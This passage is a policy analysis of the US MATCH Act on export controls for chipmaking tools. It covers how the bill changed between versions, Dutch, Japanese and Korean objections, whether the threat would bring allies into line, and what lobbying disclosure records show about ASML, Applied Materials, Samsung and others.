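The bill has become milder since the spring. The table compares the June text with two earlier versions: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), drafted in March and introduced in April, and Baumgartner's (2026) committee version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*.

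| | Original bill | Committee version, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
| DUV immersion machines | All | Apparently all | Apparently all |
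| Other tools automatically covered | Everything that already needs a licence for China, and several named types | Everything the US or an ally already presumes against exporting, and two control categories | Two control categories |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named, along with affiliates and research partners | Not named | Not named |
| Certifications to Congress | No provision for secrecy | No provision for secrecy | May be confidential |

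The later versions give allies as much time by default as the original text gave them with its full extension. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, allies would have until mid-August 2027, or mid-October with an extension. Under the original text, they would have had until mid-May without an extension.

Removing Hua Hong, a foundry that mostly makes older chips, also helps toolmakers, because they could keep selling it ordinary equipment unless officials found that it made advanced chips.

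The change on servicing is unclear. Both later versions apply the presumption of denial to exports, but for servicing mention only a licence. However, they also require officials to certify every year that applications to service listed factories are reviewed "under the same standard", in a clause that follows one on the presumption of denial. This could mean that servicing faces the same presumption, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike. Much of ASML's income from servicing in China could depend on how the Commerce Department interprets the phrase.

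News reports in late 2026 often described the older, stricter terms. DutchNews wrote in November and December that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines in China. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported a 150-day deadline for allies. These terms may come from the Senate's separate bill, S.4281. ChinaTalk found that the House and Senate bills were originally the same in substance, though the Senate's put more emphasis on "positive incentives" for allies. Negotiators could still choose either deadline.

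### Where the bill stood on 8 December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in the spring. In July, members of Congress moved to add it and two bills on AI chips to the defence act. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act.

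On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures in the defence bill for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Two days later Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that export controls from several senators, including the MATCH Act's sponsor Pete Ricketts, were "baked into" the Senate's version of the bill (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

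Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

A delay until January, when a new Congress meets, would make the bill expire, and its sponsors would have to start again. They would also lose the advantage of Republican majorities in both houses. But Gallego expects enough support for further limits on China's access to chip technology, so a delay would probably not end the pressure on allies.

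### Why its supporters want a law

Ricketts argues that China will build its own advanced chip industry unless the United States and its allies keep it from getting the necessary machines. American negotiators have asked the Netherlands and Japan for tighter controls since the Biden administration, and supporters see the bill as the next step after years of limited results. Their strongest example is the gap between American and allied rules on servicing the machines.

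ChinaTalk says allied companies earn up to 25 percent of their revenue from servicing tools in China. For ASML the true share is probably about 4 percent, so the unfairness to American companies is smaller than the 25 percent figure suggests. The security argument for limiting servicing does not depend on the revenue, because a cheap repair can keep an expensive machine running.

The bill is also meant to constrain the White House. ChinaTalk notes that the Commerce Department has not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered loosening some. The MATCH Act would require the department to keep strict controls on American tools, so the president could not trade them away in talks with Beijing. ChinaTalk overstates the effect by calling it nearly permanent, since all three House texts expire after five years.

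Congress could make the administration's diplomacy easier by making the decision itself. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said about another China law that being able to "refer things to the Hill" was useful in negotiations. The White House seems to be doing something similar with Europe. A senior European official said that when the EU complained about the MATCH Act, the White House replied that Congress was acting on its own, 葉 reported. This is Putnam's idea that a small win-set can help a negotiator, although the tactic works only if the other side believes the president could not have stopped the bill.

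Since 2022, American toolmakers have wanted allied competitors to face the same rules they do, and parts of the bill seem written to suit them. Officials could not extend the deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under another clause, the bill does not direct officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice. These clauses protect American companies from losing sales to Tokyo Electron, but strict controls on all toolmakers could still end those sales. American toolmakers still earn a great deal in China, so they have reason to prefer rules that are equal but fairly loose.

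Voters seem to favour limits on chip sales. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey, 57 percent of Americans supported strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed it. In its report on the survey, IANS mentions no question about tools or penalising allies.

### Objections from The Hague, Brussels and Beijing

The Dutch cabinet objects mainly to the bill's reach. In November it told Politico that American control over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told MPs the restrictions went "far, far too far", Quell reported. He was working with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU, and was preparing for it to pass.

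Sjoerdsma also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The June text does not go that far by itself. It automatically covers immersion machines, but ASML also sells China many dry lithography machines, which factories making older chips could keep buying. Sjoerdsma could still be right, because China is so far behind in lithography that American officials might decide dry machines also meet the test for a key tool.

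Investors expect something in between. JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, assuming the bill would end Chinese sales of ASML's less advanced tools, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). The cut is about half of China's expected share of ASML's 2026 sales, so the bank apparently assumes ASML will keep some Chinese business or sell more elsewhere.

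The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, not impose them on each other. Trade ministers from EU member states have also complained. In July, Beijing called the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence act a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

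The Dutch campaign has been unusually public. Ministers went to Washington twice in quick succession in the spring and early summer. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma as visibly annoyed after the second visit. In December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf for talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

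One reason is that private talks with the Commerce Department could not settle the matter. The department can adjust a rule, but the Dutch now have to persuade members of Congress, most of whom have no regular dealings with The Hague. Dutch MPs had also asked about the bill repeatedly, so Sjoerdsma had to take a public position. He said that the Netherlands "cannot accept" the law, so backing down would be politically difficult for him, and that may strengthen his bargaining position in Washington.

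The protests also show Beijing that the Dutch government is resisting the bill. After the Nexperia dispute, this could help the Netherlands in its relations with China even if the bill passes.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have been less prominent in the public argument, although their companies also have a lot at stake. The bill would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Tokyo Electron may have more to fear than ASML in the long run, because Chinese toolmakers are much closer to replacing its etching and deposition machines than they are to replacing ASML's machines. A factory that could no longer get its Tokyo Electron machines serviced would have a strong reason to switch to Chinese ones.

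Japan's government is less free to oppose Washington. China has been restricting exports to Japan since January 2026 in a dispute over Taiwan, and Japan relies on American military protection. Japan can also let the Netherlands lead the opposition and benefit from any changes the Dutch obtain. But its caution over servicing suggests it would dislike the bill, which could also end its exemption from the 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule.

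South Korea's interests are more divided. The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would spare Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants from the new controls, though they would still need yearly American licences. It is unclear from the text whether the exemption would cover a large extension to an old plant. Both companies would gain if CXMT and YMTC struggled to maintain their machines. Korean toolmakers would lose some of those customers, but they have already had to follow American rules for their most sensitive products since 2024. South Korea therefore stands to lose less from the bill than the Netherlands does, and its largest companies might quietly welcome it.

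### Would the threat work?

The best evidence that threats can make an ally align is the Dutch decision in September 2024 to require export licenses for ASML's older machines, after the United States claimed control over some shipments. But that decision cost ASML almost nothing, whereas adopting the MATCH Act's controls could cost it a tenth of its revenue.

The obvious precedent for allied resistance is the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, when European governments ordered their companies to defy American sanctions. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak because Reagan extended his sanctions with little warning, whereas allies have known for years what Washington wants on chips. It also argues that the Dutch and Japanese already tolerate the foreign direct product rule in other countries, and that chip controls threaten a few companies' income, while the pipeline mattered to Europe's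 energy security. In its view, allies that have put up with American threats over Greenland and NATO will not break with Washington over chip controls.

These are good reasons to expect a milder dispute than in 1982, but the third is only partly convincing. The 1982 dispute was also about sovereignty, and Sjoerdsma makes the same complaint now. Dutch officials see ASML as a source of national influence, so they would not accept that only a company's profits are at risk.

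The MATCH Act would change the choice described in the earlier example of two supplier states, where a state that kept selling faced a penalty but still made the sale. Under the bill, ASML would need American permission whether or not the Dutch government agreed to match American controls, so refusing to match them would bring little extra income. The Dutch government would mainly be choosing whether The Hague or Washington blocks the sale.

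ASML and the Dutch government may disagree about whether a Dutch rule would be better than an American one. A Dutch rule would give ASML a better defence under China's 2026 decrees, but adopting it would expose the Dutch government to Chinese retaliation, perhaps against carmakers or electronics firms. If Washington imposed the rule, Dutch ministers could tell Beijing that they had opposed it. So the threat of an American rule might fail to produce a Dutch one, even though ASML would prefer it.

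A willing ally might also be unable to comply in time. Allied governments can extend their lists of controlled tools within 240 days, since Japan took about six months to do so after the January 2023 understanding and the Netherlands about seven. But the bill also requires limits on sending almost anything to particular factories, and as of March 2025 Dutch and Japanese law gave those governments little power to restrict sales to particular customers. In Putnam's terms, failing to comply for this reason would be involuntary defection, which a penalty would do little to prevent.

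The bill requires officials who extend the deadline to accept the risk that China will use the extra time to stockpile tools. Chinese companies stockpiled tools before the 2023 controls, and they have known about the MATCH Act since the spring of 2026.

Even if the threat worked, Washington would still depend on allied officials. American investigators cannot easily find out whether a company's engineer in Shanghai has fitted a spare part, so they would want help from the company's home government. A resentful ministry could obey the rule while doing little to look for violations. ChinaTalk expects that the Trump administration will also enforce no more than it has to.

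### Removing American parts

The bill leaves foreign toolmakers little room to escape American law by using fewer American parts. It covers any item with even a trace of controlled American content, as well as items containing chips made with American technology. Almost every chip in the world fits that description, so to escape the law ASML would have to find new sources for its most basic electronics as well as for specialised parts, such as the DUV light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

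The greater risk may come from the power to restrict how allied firms use American components. A Japanese toolmaker that fears losing access to an American valve or power supply can look for a Japanese one, even if the finished machine would still fall under American law. American component makers would then lose business because of a rule aimed at China. American controls on satellite technology may have had a similar effect.

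Chinese toolmakers would have the strongest reason to replace foreign parts, because the bill lists every one of them. Cutting off the Dutch and Japanese components they can still buy could slow Chinese tool production for some years. It would also guarantee customers to any Chinese company that learned to make the missing parts.

### Nvidia's exceptions and Pax Silica

While Congress considers stricter rules for allied toolmakers, the administration has loosened some of its own limits on chips. It has argued with Congress over selling Nvidia chips to China, first the H20, which was designed for the Chinese market, and then the more powerful H200. Officials still allow H200 sales case by case, according to Faisal.

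The timing makes the American request harder for an ally to defend at home. Martin found that states leading sanctions got more help when they visibly bore heavy costs, and the H200 sales reduce the United States' costs. The defence package also treats chips and tools differently. Another bill in the package, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class processors to China for 18 months, while the MATCH Act's controls on tools would last five years.

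There is a reasonable case for treating processors and chipmaking tools differently. A processor becomes outdated in a few years, but a lithography machine can make new processors for decades. American toolmakers would also face the five-year limits. A law that stops the president from trading away controls on American tools would give allies some assurance that Washington will not leave them as the only ones refusing sales, though it would give them no such assurance about the H200.

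Washington also offers allies a place in Pax Silica, an American-led pact to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and rely less on Chinese technology. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia belong to it. Darroch reported that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, hoping to convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

That has not worked so far. Sjoerdsma said in November that talks with the United States were going well, but then a scandal over Nvidia and smuggled chips brought new calls for action against China. Joining Pax Silica was a gesture to the administration, which runs the pact, but the threat came from Congress. It gave Congress nothing it had asked for, such as a limit on servicing. The pact may still help the Dutch if it gives them a say in which tools count as chokepoints. The bill's June text requires officials to consult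 allies on this, which the April version did not.

The House bill offers allies very little in return for complying. It would require officials to report to Congress on what further incentives might persuade allies, but it provides no money for companies that lose sales and no help against Chinese retaliation.

### What would settle the argument

The two sides predict different responses from allies, Chinese factories and ASML, and most of these predictions could be checked within two years of the bill becoming law.

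| Prediction | Who would agree | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Allies will act once they face a deadline | Sponsors | New Dutch and Japanese limits on servicing and on supplies to listed factories before the deadline |
| Advanced Chinese factories cannot manage without foreign servicing | Analysts who see servicing as the main gap | Falling output or more faulty chips at SMIC within about 18 months of a cut-off |
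| Chinese engineers and suppliers will take over | ASML, and to some extent ChinaTalk | Steady output, with Chinese light sources working in ASML's machines |
| Coercion will damage cooperation | The Dutch cabinet and the European Commission | Measures to shield European companies from American law, or refusals of later American requests |
| ASML will lose sales it cannot replace | JP Morgan | Revenue in 2028 about 10 percent below the earlier forecast, without a wider slump |

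Data on Chinese factories' output would be the most useful evidence, but among the hardest to get. A stockpile of spare parts could keep output steady for a year or more, making the controls look useless before they had begun to work. Strong demand for AI chips could likewise hide ASML's losses.

If the Netherlands introduced new limits on servicing, the reason might be unclear, since the government could say it had reached the decision on its own, as it did in 2024. The clearest sign that the threat itself had worked would be a Dutch servicing rule adopted after Congress had dropped or postponed the bill, with ministers citing the risk that it might return. If the bill passes, outsiders may not learn exactly how far each ally has aligned its controls, because the June text lets American officials keep their certification to Congress confidential. That confidentiality could help a government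 that wanted to comply without admitting it.

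## What lobbying records show

ASML's American subsidiary must report its lobbying to Congress every quarter. ASML US's first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists the MATCH Act in three of its four subject areas. The bill's sponsors did not introduce it until April, so ASML was lobbying on it while they were still drafting it. Companies do not have to state on the form whether they support a bill or what changes they want.

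American filings are the most detailed public record of lobbying on chip controls. Much less is public about lobbying in The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei, where governments decide what controls of their own to adopt.

### What each place makes public

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies with their own lobbyists and the lobbying firms they hire file separate reports. Each report gives a total sum, the subjects and bills concerned, the agencies contacted and the lobbyists' names. Filers round sums to the nearest $10,000, and ProPublica points out that some include money that does not belong there, such as the cost of lobbying state governments. Since January 2025, the reporting thresholds have been $3,500 a quarter for lobbying firms and $16,000 for organisations with their own lobbyists. ProPublica lists the earlier thresholds of $3,000 and $13,000. A company's own total should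 include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts the same money twice.

The law covers contact with members of Congress, their staff and senior officials. Contact with an ordinary licensing officer usually doesn't count. Written comments on a published rule don't count either, and neither do a company's talks with an agency that is investigating it. TSMC therefore did not have to report discussions with Commerce Department investigators about the dies that reached Huawei.

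In 1987, Toshiba's lobbyists had to register as foreign agents with the Justice Department. Since 1995, lobbyists for foreign companies have generally been able to file with Congress instead, as long as a foreign government is not the main beneficiary.

| Place | What becomes public | Main gap for export controls |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yearly spending in broad ranges, policies of interest, and meetings with Commission managers | National governments decide most export licences |
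| Netherlands | Ministers' diaries, and documents on request | Officials can withhold company secrets; no compulsory national register as of early 2025 |
| Taiwan | Registered attempts to influence laws and policies, under an act in force since 2008 | Does not cover how officials decide a particular licence |
| Japan | Political donations, and summaries of comments on draft rules | No lobbying register |
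| South Korea | Some comments on draft rules | No lobbying register |

South Korea largely bars anyone but lawyers from taking money to lobby officials. Companies there lobby through their own staff, law firms and trade associations, none of which has to publish its contacts with ministries.

ASML publishes more than these rules require. Its advocacy report for 2025 (ASML 2026) lists its entries in the EU, American and German registers and gives total spending of €1.77 million. That total equals the sum of its payments to associations and similar groups, so it excludes spending on ASML's own lobbyists and the firms it hires in Washington.

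### Spending in Washington

The table mixes yearly totals with single quarterly filings, so its rows are not a ranking. The yearly figures come from Applied Materials (2026), Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, SK, and Hyundai Motor Increased US Lobbying Funds Last Year* and *Twice as Many Lobbyists for the Big Five Groups*, and Miller's *Understanding TSMC's Influence Through Lobbying Efforts in Washington* (2026). The quarterly figures for Applied Materials and KLA come from the investor site Quiver Quantitative.

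| Filer | Reported spending ($ million) | Export-control matters listed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 1.91 (2022), 1.99 (2023), 2.41 (2024), 3.34 (2025), 0.76 (first quarter of 2026) | MATCH Act |
| KLA | 0.34 and 0.17 (single filings for the second and fourth quarters of 2025) | Controls on chipmaking tools, no bill |
| ASML US | About 0.28 to each of two outside firms, over four reports each | "Export controls" in 2024, MATCH Act in 2026 |
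| Tokyo Electron | 0.5 contributed by its parent (2023 registration) | "Export controls", no bill |
| Samsung companies | 5.79 (2022), 6.98 or 5.45 (2024) | Totals not broken down by subject |
| SK companies | 5.27 (2022), 5.59 (2024) | Totals not broken down by subject |
| TSMC | 3.28 (2025) | Controls on AI hardware, changes to the Entity List, no bill |
| SEMI | 0.47 (second quarter of 2026) | MATCH Act, Chip Security Act and at least six other bills |

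SEMI is the international trade association for chipmaking suppliers. Both figures for Samsung in 2024 come from OpenSecrets, a group that compiles American filings. *Samsung spend $5.45 million lobbying the US government last year* (Farooqui, 2025) gives the lower one. The two figures may cover different Samsung companies, since the 2022 total includes the battery maker Samsung SDI.

Applied Materials' lobbying spending rose by only 4 percent in 2023, the year after the October 2022 export controls. It should have risen more sharply if the controls were driving it. It had risen by 58 percent in 2022, when Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Samsung's spending also rose that year, starting in the quarter when the act became law. Applied Materials' next large rise, of 39 percent, came in 2025, when companies were also lobbying on tariffs and a major tax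 law.

Tariffs seem to have mattered a great deal to Korean companies in 2025. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG together spent $10.13 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Financial News (2025). LG Electronics, which tariffs had hit hard, more than tripled its spending.

These sums are tiny compared with the business at stake. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research*, a page of news summaries. Losing 1 percent of that to a new rule would cost them $190 million, 57 times what Applied Materials spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025. A company can therefore care intensely about export controls without spending much on lobbyists, and past a certain point, hiring more of them may add little.

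### How much of the money concerns export controls

The law does not require companies to break down their lobbying spending by subject. In the second quarter of 2026, SEMI (2026) reported a total of $470,000 for nine subject areas, from chemical regulation to workforce training. It listed almost all of its export-control bills under trade, along with bills on medical supplies and the Export-Import Bank.

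The website Congress.wiki divides each filing's total evenly among its subjects. This method would assign about $52,000 of SEMI's spending to trade. It would also assign three-quarters of the money in ASML's filing for early 2026 to areas that include the MATCH Act, because ASML listed the bill under trade, manufacturing and science. But ASML also listed the CHIPS Act under all three. The estimate therefore depends more on how filers fill in the form than on what the lobbyists did.

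KLA's lobbying filings cover only two broad subjects, Chinese trade policy and support for research, so export controls probably took up a substantial part of its lobbying. TSMC's spending is much harder to divide by issue. Its filing for the second quarter of 2025, which covered $970,000 of spending according to Quiver Quantitative, combined the Entity List and AI hardware with taxes, patents, immigration and air pollution rules.

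Changes in what a company reports lobbying on, and in whom it employs to do it, can be more informative than its total spending. ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the third quarter of 2024 named one in-house lobbyist and mentioned export controls once, in brackets. The bills it listed concerned subsidies, Taiwan and tax. By early 2026 the company had four lobbyists, including a former senior staff member of the House of Representatives, and was reporting work on an export-control bill, the MATCH Act. The bill very probably became a priority for ASML's Washington office, whatever share of the office's budget it took up.

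Tokyo Electron's American subsidiary, Tokyo Electron U.S. Holdings, registered its own lobbyists on 28 August 2023, five weeks after Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists export regulation and workforce development as priorities. But the bills in the company's earlier filings concern taxes and the construction of chip plants, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Tokyo Electron U.S. Holdings, Inc*. In early 2025 an outside lobbyist also discussed export controls with the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Council on the company's behalf, according to Girard's *Lobbying Report* (2025).

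Tokyo Electron's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) again lists export controls without naming a bill. But a person quoted in a news report on Stockopedia that spring said Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were all lobbying on the MATCH Act. The law requires bill numbers only as far as practicable, so searching the filings for "MATCH Act" would miss some of the companies lobbying on it.

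### What companies asked the Commerce Department for

Written comments on rules reveal more than lobbying reports, because companies have to explain in them what they want. Since 2022, companies have mainly asked for the same rules for competitors, exemptions, narrower definitions, more time and permission to keep servicing machines. The table lists who stood to gain from each request and what American rules later provided.

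| Request | Who gained most from it | What later rules did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of competitors | American toolmakers | In December 2024, covered tools made in South Korea, Taiwan and Israel but exempted Japan and the Netherlands |
| Exemptions | Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, for their Chinese plants | Gave waivers in 2022 and lasting permission in 2023, then replaced it with yearly licences |
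| Narrower definitions | Suppliers of factories that make both old and new chips | In October 2023, limited some restrictions to the building where advanced production takes place |
| Time to adjust | Toolmakers that buy parts in China | Let American and allied companies go on using some Chinese parts suppliers until the end of 2025 |
| Permission to service | Allied toolmakers with American staff | In October 2023, eased the limits on Americans who work for companies based in allied countries |

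American toolmakers made their case for equal treatment partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). In January 2024 it told the Commerce Department that companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could still supply advanced Chinese factories with tools and support that American companies had to withhold. It wanted Washington to persuade those governments to adopt similar controls. ASML also pays dues to the SIA (€110,000 in 2024 and €60,000 in 2025), so an association's letter may ask for something that a member does not want.

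Korean chipmakers were more concerned with their own factories in China. The CHIPS Act limits how much companies that take its subsidies may expand there for ten years. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in March 2023, including a 5 percent limit on growth at plants making advanced chips. South Korea's government and chip industry asked for 10 percent and a looser definition of older chips. These limits were a condition of the subsidies, separate from the export controls, but both affected the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian.

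Toolmakers mostly wanted to face the same rules as their rivals, while chipmakers with Chinese plants wanted exceptions for those plants. Both groups asked for clearer definitions and more time because they had to work out which shipments were legal.

Micron wanted something different from Samsung and SK Hynix. It has no factory in China that makes memory wafers, so it can support tighter controls on tools without endangering one. Stockopedia reported that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, discussed the MATCH Act in two closed-door meetings with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The contrast suggests that Samsung and SK Hynix do not publicly ask for such controls because they have plants in China, although Micron, as an American company, also has less reason to worry about offending Washington or Seoul.

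### Did the requests change the rules?

Comparing a proposed rule with the final one, the usual test of lobbying influence, rarely works for chip controls. The Commerce Department issued its main rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 as "interim final" rules, which took effect with little or no delay, and invited comments afterwards. Any response to the comments appears in the next version, perhaps a year later, when the technology and the politics have also changed. The department's explanations also summarise comments by topic without naming the companies that sent them.

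The final rule on subsidy conditions, issued in September 2023, kept the proposed 5 percent limit, so the Korean side lost on its main request. But the department agreed to measure capacity by the year instead of by the month, which helps memory makers because their output rises and falls with demand. It also dropped a proposed $100,000 ceiling on certain transactions. Korean lobbying may not explain these changes, since American companies with plants in China also wanted flexibility, and officials may simply have concluded that monthly figures were impractical.

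The Korean companies' lobbying does not seem to have won them lenient terms. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Worry About US Negotiations Despite Lobbying Record $10 Million* described the act's conditions as strict, even though both companies had spent record sums and hired former officials. Both later received subsidies under the act, including about $4.7 billion for Samsung, but lobbying may not have been the reason, since Washington wanted their factories anyway.

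Written comments do not explain the most valuable concession to the Korean companies. The US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix their first waiver within days of the October 2022 rules, two months before comments were due. In October 2023, after talks between the two governments, South Korea's presidential office announced the lasting permission that replaced the waiver. The companies had surely explained their problem to both governments, but in meetings that left little public record.

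The SIA's request of January 2024 looks more successful, because the December 2024 rule covered three of the five countries the association had named, though not Japan or the Netherlands. But the rule also restricted American companies' own factories abroad, which the toolmakers almost certainly did not want. American officials had already been pressing allies for tighter controls before the SIA wrote, so they would probably have acted without its letter.

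In a more recent case, the MATCH Act's sponsors dropped a ban on selling cryogenic etching tools anywhere in China, Tom's Hardware reported. These tools etch deep holes at very low temperatures and are useful for making tall stacks of NAND memory. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which both sell them, were reportedly lobbying on the bill. But Chinese companies could barely get the tools anyway, according to Tom's Hardware, so the sponsors gave up little. They may have dropped the ban to win votes in committee or to reassure Japan.

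To show that a company's lobbying changed a rule, a researcher would need to know what officials planned to do beforehand. Internal government drafts, or testimony from somebody who worked on them, would be better evidence than a match between a company's letter and the rule, since officials may have already agreed with the company. Failed requests are also evidence. The Korean side may have had some say over the smaller changes, but its failure to raise the 5 percent limit shows that its influence was limited.

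### Lobbying that leaves no record

Some of the most important lobbying for ASML comes from the Dutch government, which does not file reports under the American lobbying law. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress to oppose the MATCH Act. "It's exceptional that I'm coming here," he said in an interview carried by The Star (*The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). ASML's own spending in Washington therefore understates the lobbying on its behalf, since the company needs fewer lobbyists when its government argues its case.

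Other meetings become public by chance. The Commerce Department posted photographs of ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, with Lutnick that spring. ASML's filing for the period would show that it lobbied the department, but the form does not require the date of a meeting or the name of the official. SK Hynix's meetings with Commerce officials about its Dalian factory became public only because people familiar with them talked to reporters.

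Less is known about how companies lobby their own governments. ASML's payments to VNO-NCW, the main Dutch employers' federation, rose from €487,000 in 2024 to €1.07 million in 2025. This accounts for the whole increase in the total ASML published, but it may have had nothing to do with export controls, because VNO-NCW also works on taxes, labour and planning. ASML can also speak to Dutch ministers directly. A minister's diary might record a meeting and its general subject, while the company's estimate of what a servicing ban would cost could remain confidential.

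The records also overrepresent large companies with American offices. A Taiwanese contractor or a small Korean toolmaker may speak to its ministry only through an association, and a carmaker may raise export controls during a meeting about something else. Toyota's reported warning to Tokyo about Chinese minerals became public through unnamed sources. Even if Japan had a lobbying disclosure law like the American one, Toyota's filing might have listed only "trade policy", the amount spent and the name of the ministry.
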